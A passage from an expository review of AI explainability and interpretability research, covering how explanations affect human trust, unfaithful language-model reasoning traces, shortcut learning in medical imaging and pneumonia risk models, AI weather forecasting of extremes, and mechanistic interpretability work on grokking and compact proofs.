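For generative AI, the newest figures come from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis that AI agents run and update. In October 2026 it covered 420 papers. People with AI help again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The improvement over people alone was larger when the AI gave explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues call this comparison exploratory, and it cannot show that explanations helped people judge when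 to trust the AI, because when the AI is the stronger partner, simply persuading people to follow it would also increase the improvement.

### Explanations that nobody can check

Language models can explain any answer fluently, even a wrong one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied how such explanations affect people who cannot work out the answer themselves. They gave high school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

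There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers. Others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before it answers), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. The reported results imply these rates of acceptance:

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
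| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. That seems too harsh on the traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2. Still, only explanations that argued both for and against an answer noticeably raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of five or six points could easily be chance, and the result needs to be tested in a larger trial.

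People can often check a factual claim against its sources, but those who trust an AI most may be the least likely to do so. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), people with more trust in the AI used its explanations slightly more often (r = 0.26) and the underlying evidence slightly less often (r = −0.29). One participant who looked at the evidence wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

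### When explanations do help

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) proposes that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. This would account for many of the disappointing results. For example, highlighting the word "refreshing" in a beer review does not show that the review as a whole is positive, so the reader still has to read it.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. On harder mazes, explanations reduced this overreliance, because checking them was much less work than solving the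 maze. The reduction was greater when the explanation was easier to understand. Overreliance also fell when the experimenters paid more for correct answers, so it is not just a fixed weakness of human thinking.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think earlier experiments found no benefit partly because the explanations saved people too little work. In a reading test, for example, following the AI's written explanation takes about as much effort as reading the passage. But answers in their own maze task are unusually easy to check, since anyone can trace a path and see whether it reaches the exit. Fok argues that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes the AI's answer easy to verify. A heat map over a suspicious patch on a scan shows a radiologist where to look, but not whether the patch is cancer.

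A path through a maze is useful as an explanation even if the AI found the exit in some other way, because the person is checking the answer rather than the AI. But if someone reads an explanation to decide whether the model will be right next time, the explanation also has to be faithful to what the model computes.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) warn that false but convincing explanations give people unsupported confidence in AI. It is hard to check whether an explanation is faithful because people usually have no other account of the model's computation to compare it with.

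One way around this is to change the model and see whether the explanation changes too. Saliency maps, which are pictures of the pixels that influenced a classification, were an early target. A common kind gives each pixel the score

importance of pixel i = |∂(output) / ∂(pixel i)|

so a pixel is important if a tiny change in it would change the output a lot. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random numbers. Some of the maps still looked plausible, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recount. Randomising the weights destroys what the network learned in training. A map that hardly changes when this happens cannot be showing what the network learned.

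Designing a network to be interpretable does not guarantee faithful explanations either. Some older language networks compute an attention weight for each position in a sentence. Madsen and colleagues point out that an earlier, opaque part of the network has already mixed information from different words, so the weight on a position may be a poor guide to the word originally there, although people often took a high weight to mean that the word was important. The partly transparent designs that Rudin and Grote favour may have the same problem, because a readable part may receive its inputs from an unreadable one.

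People can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

### Dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested a very large number of places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 tests will give a positive result by chance.

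Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability research can produce false findings, like the brain-scan study that appeared to detect activity in a dead salmon. They gave BERT, a language model, random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that makes predictions from a network's internal activity, to tell whether a review was positive. It did better than chance. The random weights probably scrambled the words without erasing them, which left the probe enough information to learn the task itself. A probe's success therefore does not show that the network has learned anything about the subject, or that it uses the information.

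Their remedy is to run the same analysis on many copies of the network with random weights, and to ask how often a random copy does as well as the trained network:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

A small p means random computation rarely produces a result this good. They applied this test, with 20 random copies, to three findings of the kind researchers usually obtain with probes. For sentiment in film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers passed the test. The third probe estimated the latitude and longitude of places from the activity in another language model, whose final layers clearly beat the random copies.

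The test is coarse with so few copies. The lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the result misses the 5 per cent threshold if even one random copy happens to do well. The film review result shows that beating random guessing was the wrong standard, but it doesn't prove that BERT learns nothing about sentiment.

Méloux and colleagues call passing this test "a very low bar", because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. Suppose a network has two pathways, and either one is enough to produce some behaviour. One researcher shows that the first pathway can produce the behaviour alone, and another shows the same for the second. Both experiments are sound, but neither pathway is the only mechanism. Switching off one may not change the behaviour, because the other can still produce it.

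They propose to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. The quality of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average, over the questions q, of the error D(true answer to q, answer that e gives)

where a lower value is better. A question might be what the network would output if someone switched off a certain neuron. If exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest average error, the data can in principle single it out. If several tie, researchers should report that uncertainty instead of presenting whichever one they found first.

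This would make claims about networks easier to test, but it is still a proposal. The experiments cover only the comparison with random copies, and only for probes. By the same standard, how often a model is right on a given set of cases is a well-posed question with one answer. That supports Shen's preference for testing behaviour, at least when the test set represents the cases that matter.

### A language model's account of its own reasoning

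Méloux and colleagues, citing several earlier experiments, describe a language model's reasoning traces as typically unfaithful to its computation. Many people nonetheless read the traces as a record of how the model reached its answer, because they look like one. Any answer has many plausible justifications, and a model that is good at producing plausible text can write one whether or not it describes what happened. Palod and colleagues cite other researchers who say that the final answer can be correct even if the trace makes no sense to a reader. Users of the leading commercial models usually see only what appears to be a summary of the trace, and that summary may be unfaithful to the trace.

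Readers cannot be expected to notice when an explanation is unfaithful. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people saw language models' answers one at a time, some with genuine explanations and some with unfaithful ones. The participants rated both as equally trustworthy.

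## How can inspecting a model show that it will fail on new data?

Inspecting a model before anyone uses it can reveal that it relies on a shortcut, which would make it fail in other settings. Inspection has exposed several such failures in advance, though it works much better when people already have some idea what to look for.

### Why a high test score can hide a shortcut

Suppose a model has to diagnose a disease from chest X-rays, and half the patients have it. A sign in the lungs matches the diagnosis 80 per cent of the time at every hospital, because the disease causes it. A marker on the film matches the diagnosis 95 per cent of the time at the hospital that supplied the data, perhaps because the ward with the sickest patients has its own scanner. At other hospitals the marker matches only 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Suppose also that the sign and the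 marker are independent among patients with the same diagnosis.

The most accurate rule for the first hospital adds up the evidence in log-odds. Each feature counts for the disease if it points that way and against it otherwise, with these weights:

marker: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94

sign: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The marker has the larger weight, so it determines the prediction whenever it conflicts with the sign. Among 1,000 patients, the two conflict about 230 times, and the marker is correct in 190 of those cases. The best rule is therefore to use the marker alone and ignore the lungs.

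| Rule | Accuracy on test cases from the same hospital | Accuracy at a new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the marker | 95% | 50% |
| Follow the sign | 80% | 80% |

A held-out test set from the first hospital cannot reveal the problem, because its X-rays carry the same markers. A larger test set from there would only measure the 95 per cent accuracy more precisely. Anyone choosing between the two rules by test score would pick the one that fails elsewhere.

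Inspection can expose the problem without X-rays from another hospital. The prediction changes whenever someone switches the marker on an image, but never when they alter the sign of disease, so the model must be relying on the marker. To recognise this as a problem, they also need to know that the marker has no medical connection with the disease, and that knowledge isn't in the model.

### Pneumonia and asthma

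*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Researchers at several institutions trained models and compared them by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one data set, neural networks reached 0.86, while logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, reached 0.77. The networks were strong candidates for a clinical trial, but the researchers decided they were too risky and used logistic regression.

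They decided this because of another model, less accurate than the networks, that learned readable rules. One was the rule in Lipton's illustration, that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

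The rule fitted the data but was wrong for deciding which patients to send home. Suppose 5 per cent of patients with asthma die with intensive care and 25 per cent would die at home. A model trained on the records would put their risk at 5 per cent, the hospital would send them home, and a quarter of them would die. The same model may need no repair for other purposes. Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under the usual care.

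The researchers inferred that the neural networks must also have learned the asthma pattern, since the networks had trained on the same kind of records. Nobody found it by looking inside them. The researchers could have corrected this pattern, but they worried about similar ones they didn't know about. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see its weight in that model and change it.

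This worry seems to have been justified. Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the data sets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features, with a more flexible kind of readable model:

log-odds of death = constant + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve showing how the risk changes with one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. A doctor can inspect them one by one. The model learned the asthma pattern again, and it also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the scientific society AAAS, Caruana suggests that the 1990s network had also learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which the rules had never shown.

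The readable model was no less accurate here. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a black-box method that combines many decision trees. This supports Rudin's view of tables with meaningful features.

### Wolves in the snow

Explanations of a black box can also expose a shortcut. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested this by deliberately training a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

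In one experiment, 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. It got eight right but misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, a post-hoc method that highlighted the parts of each picture that mattered most to the prediction. Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

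This result is famous, but the study was small and had no comparison group. Nobody saw explanations of a good classifier, so explanations might have reduced trust in that too. Nearly half of the students had thought of the snow without seeing any explanations.

Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to choose between two classifiers that sorted online newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The original classifier had learned from message headers and authors' names, while the researchers had removed many such clues from the other's training data. The original scored 94.0 per cent on the test set and the cleaned one 88.6 per cent, but on religious and atheist websites the original scored only 57.3 per cent and the cleaned one 69.0. After seeing explanations from both side by side, people with no expertise in machine learning usually picked the classifier that did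 better on the websites, even though it had the lower test score.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Hospital data contain shortcuts that nobody put there deliberately. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2 per cent of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

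Even the score of 0.931 was misleading, because a rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would have scored 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital separately, so that knowing the hospital could not help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Another network correctly identified an image's hospital more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Heat maps showed that it used, among other things, the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right.

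To check whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in those rates. With 5 per cent pneumonia at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same sources and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the same sources and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut when it helped predict pneumonia in the training data.

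During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took their positive and negative images from entirely different places, which made networks more likely to learn differences between the sources instead of signs of disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on images collected this way. The networks lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the left–right markers, the edges of the image or the position of the shoulders.

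Saliency maps can misrepresent what a network relies on, so DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The network's log-odds of COVID rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This confirms that the network used the markers, although one pair of images cannot show how often they determined its prediction.

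### Models with the same score that fail differently

In the worked example, the training data favour the shortcut, but often the data favour neither the shortcut nor the real sign. Suppose the marker and the sign had each agreed with the diagnosis 80 per cent of the time at the first hospital. A model that followed the marker and one that followed the sign would both score 80 per cent on the test set, and training might produce either. At the new hospital, the model that followed the marker would score 50 per cent, while the one that followed the sign would still score 80.

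D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained 50 image networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The networks' accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent on the standard test set, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated versions of the images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's score on the standard test did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated images.

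The same problem appeared in a system for detecting diabetic eye disease. Ten versions of the system differed only in the random starting point of their final training. They performed similarly on images from familiar cameras, but their performance varied more on images from a camera not used in their training.

These results are bad for anyone who relies on test scores, but they also mean that a model may be able to avoid a shortcut without losing accuracy. If many models score equally well, some may rely on the right features, and developers can look for those models. They would have to repeat the check after each retraining, because a new random seed may lead to a different shortcut.

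Most of these experiments are old, and today's networks are much more capable, but shortcuts are still a problem in medical imaging. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report a COVID-19 model whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of X-rays from the same institution. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) identifies shortcut learning as a major reason so few radiology models were fit for clinical use a year into the pandemic, and warns that adding more data does not necessarily help.

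### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Snow and metal tokens are easy to recognise as shortcuts once someone points them out. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also help people who don't know what the shortcut is. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to training images as a shortcut. For example, they put the tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. To confirm that each network relied on its shortcut, they checked that adding it to other images changed the prediction to the class it had been paired with more than 85 per cent of the time.

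Researchers tested whether three methods could reveal that a network relied on a shortcut in X-ray images, such as a tag, stripes or blur. The methods were saliency maps, a measure of how much a network depends on a concept the user names, and a list of the most influential training images. People who already suspected the tag or the stripes could often confirm it, but all the methods had trouble with the blur. If people didn't know about the shortcut, the methods did not reliably reveal it. This makes sense, because a map of an X-ray without a tag has no tag to highlight, and people can't name a concept they haven't thought of. The maps also highlighted the tag even for networks that did not rely on it.

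Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts, a classifier that relied on a shortcut got a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the classifier. Even among people who had been warned, only those who could test named concepts rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

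The disagreement with the wolf experiment is smaller than it looks, because Ribeiro and colleagues used a shortcut that was visible in the pictures and included two mistakes that revealed it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful than Adebayo and colleagues, and argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. It seems safest to use explanations to form suspicions about a model, then test those suspicions by changing the input, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

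### Inspecting the model or testing it elsewhere

In this case, Krishnan's alternative to inspection would be to test the network at another hospital. This has a big advantage because nobody has to guess what might be wrong. A network that relied on background blur would do badly at a hospital whose images were sharp, even if no one worked out why.

But a test at another site cannot expose a shortcut that also works there. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A network might learn to detect the tube instead of the condition. It would score well on past X-rays at every hospital that tested it, but miss untreated patients in the emergency department. DeGrave and colleagues likewise found that patient positioning differed between COVID-positive and COVID-negative images in both of their data sets. Some of the performance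 that remained at new hospitals may therefore also have come from shortcuts.

| Flaw in the model | Test cases from the same source | Test at other sites | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on one hospital's marker | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it if someone recognises the marker |
| Relies on blur found at one hospital | Misses it | Catches it | Probably misses it |
| Relies on chest tubes, which all hospitals use | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if someone recognises the tube |
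| Rates patients with asthma as low-risk | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if someone knows how hospitals treat them |

Once someone has thought of the chest tubes, they can test for them using only X-rays taken before treatment. In this case, people can learn which test to run by inspecting the model. For asthma, there may be no acceptable test, because it would be unethical to withhold treatment to collect suitable records. The asthma case is the best answer to Krishnan, since people could find the danger by reading the model but not by testing it on any records they were likely to have.

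Testing a model on data from elsewhere also requires enough cases with known outcomes. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the network's AUC there ran from 0.745 to 0.885. Where suitable data exist, developers should still run the external test, because it can catch flaws that inspectors would never think of. But it cannot replace inspection when a shortcut is likely to hold everywhere until the model changes how people act.

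### Forecasting record-breaking weather

A model can also fail on new data without relying on a shortcut, because the new cases lie outside the range of its training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested AI models trained on weather from 1979 to 2017 on later events that broke the records of that period, including 162,751 local heat records in 2020 alone. Most of the AI models beat the leading physics-based model on ordinary temperatures, but the physics-based model did better on record heat, cold and wind at almost every forecasting range. The AI models underestimated heat records, and their errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken.

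Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models had trouble extrapolating. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reply that the comparison was unfair. The AI models were trained to minimise squared error, so each of their forecasts estimates the average of the possible outcomes, whereas the physics-based forecast simulates one possible outcome. Suppose the old record is 40 degrees, and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42. A model that forecasts the average, 39, will not predict a record even if it uses all the available information, while a single simulation will predict one about half the time.

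Wessel and colleagues therefore compared two newer AI systems with a physics-based system, all of which forecast a range of outcomes. The AI systems predicted record heat better in every region. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records in 2022 were hotter than the physics-based system's range, compared with 9 to 21 per cent for the AI systems. The AI systems also did better when compared against weather station measurements, but by a smaller margin. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used a fairer score for single forecasts and found that GraphCast and FuXi, two of the models in Zhang and colleagues' study, were the most informative about extremes in most settings.

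AI systems now appear to forecast record heat better than the physics-based system does. The evidence from Wessel and colleagues covers one year and one variable, and the ranking was less consistent when they judged the forecasts against a different reconstruction of the weather. They also do not rule out that AI models extrapolate poorly. But the dispute shows how a test on unfamiliar cases can mislead people who overlook what a model's output represents. To avoid that mistake here, they needed to understand the training objective but did not need to look inside the network.

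### Removing a shortcut

Once people have found a shortcut, they can delete the feature, edit the model, or change the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues showed that deletion can be quick. Volunteers with no training in machine learning read explanations of the bad newsgroup classifier and marked words that seemed irrelevant to religion. After three rounds, about 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the websites. The volunteers removed about 200 words on average when the method chose varied examples for them to read.

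Deleting a feature often fails because another carries the same information. In the worked example, suppose the sharpness of the image also agrees with the diagnosis 90 per cent of the time at the first hospital and 50 per cent elsewhere. If developers cover up the marker and retrain, the sharpness gets a weight of ln 9, or about 2.20, and still outweighs the sign. The test score falls from 95 to 90 per cent, and the accuracy at the new hospital stays at 50 per cent. Real X-rays contain many more such clues. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty, so covering the metal token would achieve very little.

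A readable model can be edited without retraining, but the right value for the edited term may be unknown. Caruana and colleagues could set the asthma term to zero, but the model would then treat asthma as irrelevant to risk. Patients with asthma who stay at home are at much higher risk, so an expert would have to supply a positive value that the records do not contain. Related features such as chronic lung disease might also still lower the predicted risk for the same patients.

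Changing the data gives more direct evidence of why a model fails. When Zech and colleagues gave both hospitals the same rate of pneumonia, the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals almost disappeared. Developers can also look for shortcuts before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "shortcut detectives", models that each respond to one known shortcut, such as sharpness. If a detective can separate the COVID-positive images in a data set from the negative ones, the data set contains that shortcut. Sharpness and contrast each predicted the diagnosis in one widely used public collection, but not in three compiled by medical professionals. Both methods work only for shortcuts that someone has already thought of.

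Even a successful repair usually lowers the score on the original test set, because the shortcut worked there. In the worked example, a model that uses only the sign scores 80 per cent on that test, 15 points less than the model that follows the marker. A developer judged only on the test score therefore has a reason to put the marker back.

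## Can the internal workings of a neural network show how it will generalise?

A test shows what a network does on the inputs people have tried. If people knew the algorithm the network runs, they could work out what it would do on other inputs. Researchers have recovered the algorithm in a few very small networks. In language models, they can describe what many of the parts do, but they do not yet understand the interactions between the parts well enough to predict how the model will behave in a new setting.

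### Why the algorithm matters

Suppose two programs add pairs of whole numbers below 100. One looks up the answer in a table of all 10,000 sums, and the other adds the digits and carries. Both are always right, so you couldn't distinguish them by testing numbers in that range. But the table has no entry for 250 + 310, while the carrying method gives 560. Anyone who read the code would see this difference.

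Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover a trained network's algorithm from its weights. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) traces the field's motivation to the wish to anticipate how language models will behave in situations outside their training data, where they can act in new and sometimes harmful ways.

Researchers usually start by looking for an internal feature. They might collect the passages of text on which a neuron is most active and guess what the passages have in common. Even a correct guess does not show that the network uses the feature, since probes can find information in a network that has learned nothing. Researchers therefore change the network while it runs. They can switch off a neuron by setting its output to zero. If the feature is a pattern across many neurons, they can remove only that pattern:

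new h = h − (h · v) v

Here h is the list of neuron outputs, v is the pattern (scaled so that v · v = 1), and h · v measures how strongly the pattern is present. The explanation gains support if removing the pattern changes the network's behaviour as predicted and removing other patterns does not have the same effect.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama language model that adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts: the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the neuron's activity does not mention John. If this account is right, switching the neuron off should make the model less likely to say "John" in both contexts. The size of the effect is harder to predict. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before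 a model gets a fact wrong, so a small effect wouldn't prove that the neuron is irrelevant.

### A network that adds by going round a circle

The best-understood case is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total reached 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. This is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with no information about its size. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

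The network turned out to be using trigonometry. It places each number on a circle, with the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It stores the sine and cosine of the angle, and then combines the two inputs with identities from school mathematics:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it scores each possible answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With k = 1, adding 100 and 50 means going 150/113 of the way round the circle, which is one full turn plus 37/113, so the answer is 37.

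One circle would separate neighbouring answers poorly. With k = 1, the answer 38 would score 0.998, almost as much as 37. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Wrong answers that score well on one circle score badly on others. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 on the circle with k = 14 but −0.99 on the one with k = 35. If all five counted equally, its total would be about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

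Nanda and colleagues checked this account by intervening on the network. Removing any one of the five values of k, which they called the key frequencies, from the output scores made the loss much worse, and removing all five reduced performance to chance. Removing everything else cut the loss by 70 per cent, so whatever the explanation left out was slightly harmful. They also replaced the outputs of 433 of the 512 neurons with values from simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged. A wrong explanation would be unlikely to pass all these checks.

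Another network trained on the same task may work differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that other researchers have named this algorithm the "clock" and found that some networks learn an alternative, the "pizza", or run several algorithms in parallel. This resembles the underspecified training that D'Amour and colleagues described. It is therefore not safe to apply an explanation of one network to another without checking it again.

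### Signs of generalisation before the test score rises

During training, the same network showed a strange pattern known as grokking. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to nearly 100 per cent. Anyone who watched only the test score would have thought that the network had memorised its training pairs and then suddenly learned to add.

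Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure what was happening inside the network. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when they keep only the five key frequencies in its output scores. *Excluded loss* is its loss on the training pairs when they remove only those five. Removing five frequencies should do little damage if the network has memorised the answers, because the memorised solution is spread across many frequencies. But if the network relies on the circles, removing those five should ruin its answers even on pairs it has seen.

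| Epochs | Ordinary loss | Internal measures | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls on training pairs, stays high on test pairs | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high | The network memorises |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat on both | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall | The circles take over |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly on test pairs | Excluded loss levels off, restricted loss keeps falling | The memorised solution disappears |

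The network had therefore built the general method well before its test score improved, but the remains of the memorised solution were still interfering with its answers. Training included weight decay, which penalises large weights. This eventually removed the memorised solution because the general method solved the task with smaller weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats the task as a competition between generalising and memorising computations, and hypothesises that no others matter much for the loss.

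This is evidence that internal measurements can reveal generalisation that a test score misses, but it was not a forecast. Nanda and colleagues chose which frequencies to track by studying the finished network, and they say they have no general way to predict when such a change will happen. The essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* makes this complaint about the whole field, noting that researchers observed grokking first and interpreted it afterwards.

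The test pairs came from the same distribution as the training pairs, so the result concerns ordinary generalisation and not a distribution shift. There were only 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could have tested the network on all of them. Understanding a network's internal workings is more valuable when there are too many inputs to test, but such networks are usually much harder to understand.

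### From an explanation to a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of how small networks work to prove that the networks are right on at least a certain share of inputs, including those nobody has tried. These proofs took far less computation than running the network on every input.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick out the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks use attention weights to set how much each of the four positions counts. Each increase of one in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so 60 gets roughly twelve times as much attention as 58. The network then copies the numbers it attends to into its output, and the largest becomes its answer.

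There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the work grows rapidly with the length of the input and the number of symbols. An explanation of how the network works lets a proof skip most cases. For the input 10, 25, 60, 40, a proof can use the fact that the order of the numbers barely matters and that the network splits into a few separate paths. Gross and colleagues show that if the network is right on certain simpler inputs, it must be right on this one. The simpler inputs keep 60 as the largest number and 40 in last place, and use at most one of the other two numbers, as in 10, 10, 60, 40. The same simpler inputs cover many other original inputs.

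| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation: run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) |
| How the network divides into paths | 95.31% | 2²⁵ (34 million) |
| Most of the explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ (2 million) |

These are averages over the 151 networks, and the true accuracy is the same in every row. The guarantee falls because the shorter proofs simplify the network and have to assume that whatever they leave out does as much damage as possible. Understanding the network better reduces the damage they have to assume. For example, the 70.2 per cent guarantee relies partly on knowing that some parts of the network hardly vary with certain inputs. Without a step that uses this, a proof of about the same length guarantees only 34.9 per cent.

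Proofs could therefore also be used to grade explanations, which is a much stricter test than asking whether an explanation sounds right. Gross and colleagues compared networks using proofs that treat the attention pattern as depending on a single quantity, the size of the number. The more closely a network fit that description, the better the guarantee, even among proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for judging explanations found in other ways, because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

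The method has been hard to extend because small errors add up. If 100 steps each introduce a random error of +1 or −1, the errors mostly cancel and their total is typically about 10. But a proof that cannot show why they cancel has to allow for a total of 100. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the tables of weights that produce the attention pattern, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

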